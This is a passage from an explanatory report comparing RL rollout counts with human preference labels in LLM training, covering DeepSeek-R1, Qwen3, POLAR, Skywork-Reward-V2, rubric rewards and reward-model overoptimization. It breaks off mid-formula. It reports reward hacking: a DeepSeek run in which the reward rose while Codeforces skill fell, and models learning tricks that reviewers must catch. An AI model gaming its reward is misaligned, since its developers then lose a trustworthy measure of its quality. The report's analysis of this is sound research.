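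The second stage produced 870,400 rollouts, or 13.2 for each of the 66,000 AI-judged helpfulness pairs, but most of those rollouts did not involve the pairs. Counting only the last 400 steps gives 3.1 rollouts per pair. That figure is an upper limit because those steps mixed general prompts with reasoning questions scored by rules, in proportions DeepSeek doesn't disclose.

### Why DeepSeek used preference rewards for only 400 steps

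DeepSeek used the reward models only at the end of R1's training because using them longer could lead to over-optimization, which it calls reward hacking. Supplementary B.5 of the preprint shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

The graph is good evidence that the reward had stopped tracking the model's overall quality. It is weaker evidence for DeepSeek's broader explanation that responses can score highly while moving away from what people prefer, because DeepSeek measured programming performance and not people's opinions. A model could become worse at programming while its ordinary answers stayed just as good. Stiennon and colleagues tested the broader claim more directly in 2020 by asking people to judge over-optimized summaries. DeepSeek also trained its reward model on AI-judged preferences,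 so this result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on human labels would have stayed reliable for longer.

The limit kept R1's preference training close to the size of earlier runs. Reward models scored at most 204,800 of its rollouts, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT and 102,400 to 204,800 for each Llama 2 PPO run. Rules scored almost all the rollouts in DeepSeek's much larger totals. Reward models scored at most 3.3% of the rollouts across R1-Zero and the second stage of R1.

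These 400 steps may still have greatly affected how R1 answered ordinary requests. Over the second stage, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek reports scores for the whole stage, so the other 1,300 steps could have contributed. R1's Codeforces rating also rose, from 1,746 to 2,029, so the released model doesn't show the decline seen in the reward-hacking run.

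The helpfulness gains warrant some caution because a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged both tests. DeepSeek had also used Arena-Hard's judging prompt to collect its preference pairs. R1's training therefore rewarded answers that a judge with similar instructions would prefer, which may have raised its Arena-Hard score more than people's opinion of its answers.

On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare two anonymous models and vote. These votes are human preference judgments, but they aren't included in R1's label count because people cast them after its training had finished.

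### What people did instead of ranking responses

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's approach as requiring minimal human labeling, but people did several jobs in the making of R1:

- Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then showed these rewrites to a language model as examples and had it rewrite more.
- People checked all the language model's rewrites for quality and consistency.
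- For some tasks outside reasoning, such as writing, DeepSeek-V3 produced a line of thought before its answer, and annotators checked the outputs for accuracy.

DeepSeek says only that the cold-start data contained "thousands" of examples. It doesn't say how many of them were rewritten by people, how many annotators it employed or how long the work took. The later fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples, including 177,812 on general topics. Annotators checked some of the general examples, but DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many.

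This work produced demonstrations and approvals, which a count of human preference labels would not include. DeepSeek says in the paper's conclusion that it used human annotation to create supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward, and ran reinforcement learning on those tasks for only hundreds of steps.

The rules also relied on earlier human work. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and the bug-fixing problems came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition sites that don't publish their official tests, so it had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases. It then used existing submissions to filter the test cases, removing those that correct solutions failed and choosing ones that incorrect solutions failed. Those submissions, written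 by people who had no part in R1, helped determine which rollouts earned a reward.

### What peer review added to the record

DeepSeek released the first preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed article on 17 September. DeepSeek first disclosed the training cost, about $294,000, in the article's supplementary material, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). That figure covers only computing, with 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data. It excludes annotators' pay and the trial runs DeepSeek did with a smaller model on other GPUs. CGTN also reports about $6 million of additional investment.

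Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that the review led DeepSeek to add other technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the revised preprint, it acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers generated by OpenAI models, but says it didn't include them on purpose.

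It is less clear which of the counts were new. The step numbers, batch sizes and reward-model data appear in the *Nature* article's methods section, but that doesn't show whether a referee asked for them or DeepSeek had already planned to include them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", meaning that other researchers could now verify and improve on its methods. Another reader objected in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence. That is a fair criticism of the main text, but the supplement has several pages on the data.

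Outsiders still can't use those pages to check the number of questions. DeepSeek released samples of its prompts, but Scientific American reports that the company didn't publish the training data with the paper. In the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement repeats the table listing 80,000 reasoning prompts, but the methods section repeats the figure of 1.6 epochs, which would require 208,000 prompts.

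## After DeepSeek-R1: counts in technical reports to December 2026

Developers kept collecting human preferences after DeepSeek-R1, and some used a small number of them to guide models that labeled far more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs of responses and that models used those judgments to sort through a pool of 40 million. Reports that gave the number of reinforcement-learning steps or prompts still often omitted the number of responses needed to calculate the number of rollouts.

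### Qwen3's 170 steps

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives only one of the three factors in the rollout formula, the number of training steps. Alibaba used GRPO to train the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning for 170 steps, on 3,995 questions whose answers a program could check. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. Yang and colleagues recommend a large batch and many responses per question but give neither number, so the rollout count is undisclosed.

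DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero show roughly how uncertain the total is. If each of Alibaba's steps used 512 responses, as each of DeepSeek's updates did, the run used 87,040 responses, or about 22 per question. If each step used 8,192, the number in each of DeepSeek's rounds of generation, the run used about 1.4 million, or about 349 per question.

Alibaba also used human preference data to train a reward model for a later stage of reinforcement learning on general tasks. It did not publish the number of human labels or rollouts for Qwen3, so the ratio between them cannot be calculated.

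### One rollout with many tool calls

In agent training, the model completes tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step, often many times before it finishes. The whole attempt is one rollout, however many calls it contains, and the training system typically scores the outcome.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt 64 tasks eight times each, with an average of 40 tool calls per attempt:

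- 64 × 8 = 512 rollouts
- 512 × 40 = 20,480 tool calls

Counting each tool call as a rollout would overstate the count by a factor of 40. Two runs with 512 rollouts each can differ enormously in computing time, since one may consist of short answers and the other of attempts that last for hours. Token counts can overstate how much the model wrote, because an attempt includes search results and program output. If a developer splits long attempts into pieces for training, the number of training examples will exceed the number of rollouts.

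An outcome reward gives the whole attempt a single score, whereas Meta's annotators judged each message in Llama 3's tool-using turns separately.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports the size of the company's agent training in tasks, with more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. That would be 85,000 rollouts with one attempt per prompt, or 1.36 million with 16.

### POLAR: 150,000 human rankings and 1.25 million prompts

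Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University published both a human label count and a set of reinforcement-learning prompts for POLAR, a family of reward models (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*). POLAR compares each response with a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference can be an essay or a piece of advice, so the method also works where a program can't check the answer.

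Most of POLAR's training used no human labels. The researchers used one language model to generate two responses to a prompt and a different model to generate a third. They then trained the reward model to score the two responses from the same model higher than a pair from different models. In all, 184 models and training checkpoints generated 3.6 trillion tokens of text for this stage.

The researchers then used 150,000 human preference labels (stated), about 4.5 times as many as InstructGPT's training rankings, to teach the reward model which differences people care about. Each label is a ranking by company staff of three responses to a prompt, from best to worst, so the labels contain 450,000 comparisons (derived, 150,000 × 3). The training loss uses only one comparison from each ranking. The best response serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above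 the worst.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers assembled 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. No human annotators helped build this dataset. People still influenced the rewards, because the 150,000 rankings had shaped the reward model, and some of the prompts were real users' questions.

Dou and colleagues trained with PPO, a rollout batch of 1,024 and one epoch, but their settings don't include the number of responses per prompt. "One epoch" could also mean one round of updates on each batch instead of one pass through all the prompts. The following figures assume a single pass with one response per prompt:

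| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts in one run | 1,250,000 × 1 | 1,250,000 |
| Batches | 1,250,000 ÷ 1,024 | about 1,221 |
| Rollouts per human ranking | 1,250,000 ÷ 150,000 | 8.3 |
| Rollouts per human comparison | 1,250,000 ÷ 450,000 | 2.8 |

The ratio of 8.3 is close to InstructGPT's 7.7 rollouts per ranking, although POLAR's rankings were shorter. Four responses per prompt would raise the ratio to 33. The researchers also trained four language models and repeated the runs with different random seeds, so the whole project used many more rollouts than a single run.

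Their experiments give some idea of how much the other ingredients added to a fixed set of human labels. They used reward models of the same size to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which initially averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. An ordinary reward model trained on the human rankings raised the average to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the stage without human labels raised it to 63.2, about twice the improvement from the ordinary reward model with the same rankings.

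The rankings were still necessary. The smaller POLAR model predicted human preferences correctly 66.3% of the time without them and 74.0% after training on them.

Comparing responses with a reference can also heavily penalize a correct answer that reaches the same result in a different way. In one example, POLAR scored answers to the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". A short correct answer that was worded differently from the reference scored −1.3. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, closer to the wrong answers, which scored between −9.5 and −10.9.

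### HelpSteer3 and the value of a human-labeled pair

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains just over 40,000 pairs of responses covering general questions, science, programming and several languages. For each pair, it includes judgments from up to three annotators, who scored their preference from −3 to 3 and gave a short written reason. The dataset therefore has about 40,000 human preference labels if each pair counts as one, or up to about 120,000 if each judgment does.

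Liu and colleagues compared HelpSteer3 with other public datasets by training the same kind of reward model on each. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2 across seven benchmarks, and the one trained on Ai2's preference mix for Tülu 3 8B averaged 68.7. Ai2's mix has nearly seven times as many pairs, and almost none of its labels come from human judgments. The HelpSteer3 model scored slightly higher on a test built from public Chatbot Arena votes, with 65.5 against 63.9.

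The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so these scores don't isolate the effect of human labeling. But they are evidence against using the number of pairs to measure a dataset's value. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9, less than the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

### How Skywork used human judgments to label more pairs

Skywork AI, owned by the Chinese company Kunlun, began with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of them contained a prompt or response written by a language model, and many of the original labels were unreliable. Skywork had people check only some of the pairs, then used their judgments to find the pairs that most needed attention and to guide other models' labeling.

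The first stage covered roughly a million pairs and ran in eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain.
2. People verified a small number of pairs, which formed the "gold" set.
3. Skywork trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models, the "silver" set, and tested it on the gold set.
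4. It searched the unverified pairs for ones resembling those that the reward model had judged wrongly or with little confidence.
5. Several language models labeled the new pairs after reading similar gold pairs as examples, and Skywork combined their verdicts.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 4 depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. If the model was wrong (p of 0.5 or less), Skywork retrieved eight similar pairs. If it was right, Skywork retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 led to four pairs and p = 0.95 led to one. A single human judgment could therefore lead to the labeling of up to eight other pairs in a round, and also serve as an example for labeling more.

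People did no labeling in the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs. Skywork kept an existing label if its best reward model ranked the pair the same way, and sent the other pairs to language models for labeling, again with gold pairs as examples. It also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs, and accepted a label if it matched the ranking from this model and from either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check and needed no new labeling.

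Skywork kept 26 million pairs that it considered reliable and discarded 14 million. In an experimental version, it reversed discarded labels and trained on those pairs as well. To check its filtering, Skywork asked people to judge a random sample, and they agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

### How many pairs people verified

Liu and colleagues describe the human work in two ways that give quite different totals. They say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and also that the team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to 78,000 to 117,000 over 39 weeks.

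| Basis for the human count | Human-verified pairs | Curated pairs per human-verified pair (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | fewer than 500,000 (stated) | more than 52 |
| Higher weekly rate | 3,000 × 39 = 117,000 (derived) | 222 |
| Lower weekly rate | 2,000 × 39 = 78,000 (derived) | 333 |

The smaller range is probably the better estimate, although both descriptions can be true because 117,000 is fewer than 500,000. A total near 500,000 would have required almost 13,000 annotations a week, more than four times the higher rate. The smaller range also fits the paper's budgeting advice, which suggests that around 100,000 carefully chosen human-verified pairs are enough for this method.

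Fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled the pairs, with some help from the paper's authors. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, about as much as 3 to 18 R1-Zero rollouts. At the highest price, 117,000 pairs would cost about $82,000 and 500,000 would cost $350,000. Even the larger total is a small fraction of the $10 million or more that Lambert estimated for Llama 3's preference data.

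These labels also differ from those Meta and OpenAI had collected. Skywork's annotators could ask models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for help, and for some pairs a model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but they followed written criteria for each pair instead of choosing the response they liked. Each decision is still a human preference label, since a person chose between two responses, but it is weaker evidence of that person's taste.

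### Agreement with the human-verified labels

Skywork compared several labeling methods by applying them to gold pairs and measuring how often the results matched the original human labels. It separated objective preferences, where one response is better on grounds such as factual accuracy, from subjective ones, where reasonable people might disagree.

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
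|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models | 87% | 77% |
| People and language models, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining people with models raised agreement by six points over people alone on objective preferences, but by only one point on subjective ones. This makes sense because a model can look up a fact or run code, but it can't determine which of two acceptable tones a person should prefer. Retrieved examples added six points on objective preferences and seven on subjective ones.

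The table shows that the combined method matched the gold labels 93% of the time and that people without tools differed from them 19% of the time. These figures do not establish how often either was right, because people created the gold labels with model tools, which favors methods that use those tools. The retrieved examples also came from the gold set, so they reflected the same annotators' standards. A method can score well by reproducing those standards even where another group of people would choose differently.

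Skywork's choice of pairs probably raised all the percentages, because it prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those its annotators couldn't decide. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, but they ranked responses to whatever prompts OpenAI gave them, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to tell whether people had become more consistent.

### What the human judgments added

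Skywork also repeated the first stage without human guidance, which better tests whether the human work mattered. The scores below are averages on reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds, using an early version of the dataset.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 |
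| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 83.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of human guidance as eight or nine points, which is right if the versions with and without guidance both include pairs whose discarded labels were reversed. Without those pairs, the difference is 4.8 points. Reversing discarded labels helped a great deal when human judgments had guided the filtering but hardly at all when they had not, presumably because models working alone often rejected correct labels.

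How people worked mattered as much as whether they were involved. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Those who also received the model-written description of each pair raised it by 1.1, and those who could use search engines and other models raised it by 3.2. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. These results complicate comparisons of label counts over time, because the least effective method is the closest to how earlier developers collected most of their labels.

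Programs or language models produced the labels for most of the benchmarks, so a high score does not always mean agreement with people. Skywork therefore ran a separate test against human judgments. Its main 8-billion-parameter reward model matched these judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

Skywork also used the reward model for reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. The resulting model averaged 40.9 on four tests of general helpfulness, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's chat model, which Meta trained with newly collected human comparisons. Language models judge those tests, which cover only part of what a chat model does, but Skywork's much smaller human effort was evidently enough to compete on them.

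### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response to a particular prompt. For a request to plan a cheap weekend in Lisbon, the criteria might be that the plan covers two days, stays within the budget and includes transport. A language model checks each response against the list. Once somebody has written the rubric, the model can use it like an answer key to score any number of rollouts, though it can still make mistakes.

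Writing a rubric creates no human preference label, because the writer does not compare responses. A person who writes ten criteria for each of 1,000 prompts produces 1,000 rubrics and 10,000 criteria, but no preference labels. A model's verdict on a single response is also not an AI-judged preference, because it involves no comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a different use of rubrics. The model compared pairs of its own responses using criteria that included some written by the company's data team, so its verdicts are AI-judged preferences.

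Language models can also write the criteria. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts covering instruction following, writing and decision-making. Another model wrote short programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. A third model scored each response against the rubric and gave it an overall mark. The method used no human preference labels or reference answers.

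The reward combined the three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) ÷ (2 + α)

The constant α sets the weight of the overall mark. For prompts without exact requirements, the program score is left out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third. Its rubric score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. If the response also passes one of two program checks and receives an overall mark of 8 out of 10, its reward with α = 1 is about 0.66.

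That response is one rollout, but the model applying the rubric made four judgments about it, one for each criterion and one overall. A developer that counted judgments instead of rollouts would report a number four times as large. Weng and colleagues trained each of their language models for about 800 steps, but calculating the number of rollouts also requires the number of responses per step.

Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised four language models' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Two of the benchmarks use programs to check whether a model followed instructions, and every model's scores rose on both. The other three are judged by language models, which may share preferences with the model that supplied the rewards.

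The reward method itself scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, a difficult test for reward models, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter reward model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge responses correctly despite differences in style, it scored 91.1 and Skywork's model scored 92.8. A method without new human preference labels came close to one built around them. But it used a larger model as the judge, and that model already scored 80.0 on RewardBench 2 without the rubrics and checks. Human preferences may also have entered indirectly through the OpenAI and Alibaba models that wrote and applied the criteria, as with GPT-4o in Tülu 3.

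### Human preference collection in 2026

Weng and colleagues used no human preference labels in 2026, and Meta did not say in its announcement of Muse Spark that year whether its physicians compared any responses. Neither is evidence that human preference collection was growing again. Growth at the largest developers could still go unnoticed, because they can collect preferences from their own users without publishing a total.

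ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Each choice is a human preference label, and the user often knows more about the question than a hired annotator would. But some users click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify them. The developer generates the two responses with different models, one better than the other, and records how often each user picks the better model's response:

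chance of picking the better model = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often careful users prefer the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If careful users prefer the better model 70% of the time, a user with η = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. The developer can estimate η from a user's past choices and discard labels from inattentive users.

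The method can't estimate both μ and η from clicks alone. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly clicking at random with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of labels by engineers or language experts, so a small set of trusted human judgments would again guide the use of a much larger one. That may be too few labels if the models are close in quality. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.6, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, wide enough to include 0.5, where attentive users can't be distinguished from random ones.

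The filter could also remove people with unusual tastes. The simplest version of the method assumes the same μ for everyone, so a careful user who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would appear inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account where that assumption fails. A developer that published its total number of clicks would also need to say how many it kept and how it chose them.

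## How the trend depends on the unit counted

The number of rollouts per human preference label fell between 2019 and 2023. After that, most developers either used no human labels or did not publish a count, so few later ratios are available. The table covers the main projects, with figures marked S if stated in the source, D if derived by arithmetic or from the described procedure, and U if undisclosed.

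| Project | Human preference labels | AI-judged preferences | Rollouts in one run | Rollouts per human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style tasks, 2019 | 5,000 choices among four (S) | 0 (D) | 2,000,000 (S) | 400 (D) |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | 60,000 choices among four (S) | 0 (D) | 2,000,000 (S) | 33 (D) |
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons (S) | 0 (D) | 1,000,000 (S) | 15.4 (D) |
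| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 rankings of four to nine (D) | 0 (D) | 256,000 (S) | 7.7 (D) |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons (S) | 0 (D) | PPO: 102,400–204,800 (D); rejection samples: U | PPO only: 0.07–0.14 (D) |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | U | U | 0, because Meta used DPO (D); rejection samples: U | U for rejection samples |
| Tülu 3 8B, 2024 | 0 (D) | 251,519 (D) | 100,000 (S, a training setting) | undefined |
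| Tülu 3.1 8B, 2025 | 0 (D) | 251,519 (D) | 1,474,560 (S) | undefined |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 0 (D) | 0 (D) | 5,324,800 (D) | undefined |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | none reported | 66,000 pairs (S) | second stage: 870,400 (D); first stage: U | undefined |
| Qwen3, 2025 | U | U | U | U |
| POLAR, 2025 | 150,000 rankings of three (S) | 0 (D) | 1,250,000 if one response per prompt (D) | 8.3 (D) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | under 500,000 pairs (S); probably 78,000–117,000 (D) | U, within 26 million curated pairs | U | U |
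| Llama 4, 2025, and Muse Spark, 2026 | U | U | U | U |
| Weng and colleagues, 2026 | 0 (S) | 0 (D) | U | undefined |

Only six rows have a ratio. POLAR's is the only one from after 2023, and it depends on an assumption about the number of responses per prompt.

The rollout counts don't rise steadily either. Tülu 3.1 used fewer rollouts than OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 project, and R1-Zero used only 2.7 times as many as that project. The source of the reward changed more clearly. Every run up to 2023 with a known rollout count used a reward model trained on human labels, whereas programs scored all the rollouts for Tülu 3, Tülu 3.1 and R1-Zero.

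### Rankings, comparisons, prompts and bits

The comparisons within a ranking overlap, so neither the number of rankings nor the number of comparisons is a good measure of how much information labelers gave the developer.

Information theory offers a common scale. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. K responses can be put in K! different orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a strict ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits:

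- a comparison of two: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- a choice of the best of four: log₂ 4 = 2 bits
- a ranking of three: log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits
- a ranking of four: log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits
- a ranking of nine: log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits

A ranking of nine is therefore worth at most about 18 independent comparisons, half the number that the usual formula gives.

These maximums assume that every order was equally likely beforehand, that there were no ties, and that the ranking contains no mistakes. If ties are allowed, four responses have 75 possible orders, or 6.2 bits. But OpenAI discarded tied pairs before training InstructGPT's reward model, so the model wasn't trained on that extra information.

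Labeler noise matters more. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each labeler independently sides with the majority view about 84% of the time, one comparison at that agreement rate gives only a little over a third of a bit about the majority view. Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who did not take the screening test and produced no training data. Their agreement rate was 77.3%, which would raise the figure to about 0.44 bits.

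A developer can recover some of the lost information by asking several people about the same pair, but only if it records how their votes split. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that reducing several verdicts to a single yes or no gives the reward model less information than the percentage who said yes. A three-to-two vote then looks the same as a five-to-nil vote.

The next table recalculates the six available ratios in each unit. All the figures are derived, and the last column uses the noise-free maximums.

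| Project | Rollouts per recorded judgment | Per comparison | Per labeled prompt | Per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style tasks | 400 | 133 | about 480 | 200 |
| GPT-2 summaries | 33 | 11 | about 40 | 17 |
| OpenAI summarization | 15.4 | 15.4 | undisclosed | 15.4 |
| InstructGPT | 7.7 | 0.2–1.3 | 7.7 | 0.4–1.7 |
| Llama 2-Chat, PPO only | 0.07–0.14 | 0.07–0.14 | undisclosed | 0.07–0.14 |
| POLAR | 8.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

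The GPT-2 figures per prompt are slightly higher than those per judgment because OpenAI sent some queries to five people. For InstructGPT and POLAR, the calculation assumes one ranking per prompt.

The fall from the GPT-2 summaries to InstructGPT appears in every column. Discarded ties would make InstructGPT's ratio per comparison higher than the table shows, but they can't plausibly explain the fall. Even if labelers always ranked four responses, OpenAI would have had to discard about 88% of the pairs for the ratio to reach the 2019 figure of 11.

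The 2020 summarization project is less settled. Its ratio was half the 2019 figure per judgment, higher per comparison and slightly lower per bit.

Llama 2's PPO runs used fewer rollouts per unit of preference data than InstructGPT, for every unit where both ratios can be calculated. The same is probably true per prompt, although Llama 2's prompt count is missing. If each of Meta's conversations, which averaged 3.9 turns, supplied 3.9 comparisons, there were about 364,000 conversations and 0.28 to 0.56 rollouts for each. Including rejection sampling could change the result, however. Two million scored responses, a low guess, would be 1.4 per comparison, just above the top of InstructGPT's range.

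POLAR's ratio is close to InstructGPT's when rankings are counted, but at least twice as high when comparisons are counted. Whether the ratio recovered after 2022 therefore depends on the unit.

### Length, repeated runs and other human work

R1-Zero had about 21 times as many rollouts as InstructGPT, but it could have generated more than 800 times as much text. At their length limits, InstructGPT's responses would total 256 million tokens and R1-Zero's about 211 billion. These totals are upper limits, and R1-Zero's early responses were short. Even so, counting rollouts misses most of the growth in computing, because a paragraph and a long chain of reasoning each count as one rollout.

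The trend also depends on whether a count covers one run or a whole project. InstructGPT's six main runs together had 46 rollouts per ranking. Comparing that figure with the 33 rollouts per label for a single GPT-2 run would show a rise from 2019 to 2022 instead of a fall.

Reusing labels causes a similar mismatch. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons accumulated over 14 weeks and several versions of the model, but its PPO count covers one run. The early versions relied on far fewer labels. Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 used the same preference pairs, so adding the pairs once for each model would count the same judgments twice.

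Preference labels are also only part of the human work. Tülu 3.1 and R1-Zero had none, but their rewards depended on reference answers, tests and rules that people had mostly written. Dividing rollouts by the number of items that supplied the reward gives a series that does rise:

| Model | Items that supplied the reward | Rollouts per item (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings | 7.7 |
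| Tülu 3 8B | 29,946 checkable prompts | 3.3 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 29,946 checkable prompts | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 80,000–88,000 checkable questions | 61–67 |

R1-Zero's figure drops to 26 if DeepSeek's number of epochs is right and its data table is incomplete, but that would still be more than three times InstructGPT's.

The items differ greatly, though, in the information they provide and the human work they require. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, all among those nine. A reference answer can be used to mark every new group of responses right or wrong. If eight of 16 responses are right, that gives 64 comparisons (8 × 8). But a reference answer can't be used to judge which of two correct responses is clearer, as a labeler could. Some items required little human work, such as the programming tests that DeepSeek had an older model write.

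The choice of unit also matters for rubrics, because a developer could count either the rubrics or the criteria in them. Counting hours worked would avoid this problem, but none of these developers published total hours for its whole project.

### Why the ratio is not a review rate

The ratio of rollouts to labels doesn't show how many rollouts people read, because the labeled responses usually come from earlier sampling. Suppose labelers compare 10,000 pairs and the developer then runs 5,000 rollouts. That gives two labels per rollout, but people may not have read any of the rollouts.

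Llama 2 is close to this case. Its annotators compared about 2.8 million responses, more than the 102,400 to 204,800 in a PPO run, but Meta had sampled those responses for annotation. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons likewise involved responses from models not yet trained with PPO.

For the earliest projects, the counts set an upper limit on the review rate, the share of rollouts that a person read. The labelers for the GPT-2 summaries saw at most 240,000 responses (60,000 × 4). If all of these were rollouts, people read 12% of the 2 million rollouts. For the style tasks with 5,000 labels, the limit is 1%. The calculation gives no useful limit for Llama 2, which had many times more labeled responses than rollouts.

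A low review rate isn't necessarily dangerous. If a model has learned a trick that appears in a fraction f of its rollouts, the chance of finding at least one example among n randomly chosen rollouts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a trick appears in 1% of rollouts, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once, and that chance is almost the same whether the run contains 256,000 rollouts or 5.3 million. The reader must also recognize the trick, which is harder in a long chain of reasoning than in a two-sentence summary. But a reader could learn more about such a problem from a few hundred rollouts chosen at random during training than from a million labels collected beforehand. Reading them would not change the ratio between preference labels and rollouts unless the readers also recorded preferences.

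### Two readings of a rising ratio

If a developer doubles the rollouts without collecting more labels, each label influences twice as many responses. This could mean that more of the model's behavior is shaped by scores that nobody has checked. It could also mean that the reward model applies what it learned from the labels to cases that people had no time to consider.

The choice depends partly on the labelers' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, "extension", labelers apply the designers' own standards to cases that the designers lack the time to decide. In the second, they supply independent evidence, and in the third, they have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI and Meta both tested candidate labelers on agreement with their own staff, which Coyne treats as a sign of extension. A reward model can also serve that purpose, and its designers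 can check and overrule its scores. It is harder to defend as a substitute for the public's authority, because a representative group might reasonably object to a program deciding millions of cases in its name, even if the program usually predicted the group's preferences correctly.

The rest of the disagreement is empirical. If the reward model simply applies the labelers' judgment to more responses, further optimization against the same labels should keep producing responses that people prefer. Quality should eventually fall if the reward model reflects that judgment less accurately as optimization continues, and extra labels should delay the fall.

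Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this at OpenAI without the expense of human labelers. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

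The gold score first rose and then fell. Its shape depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

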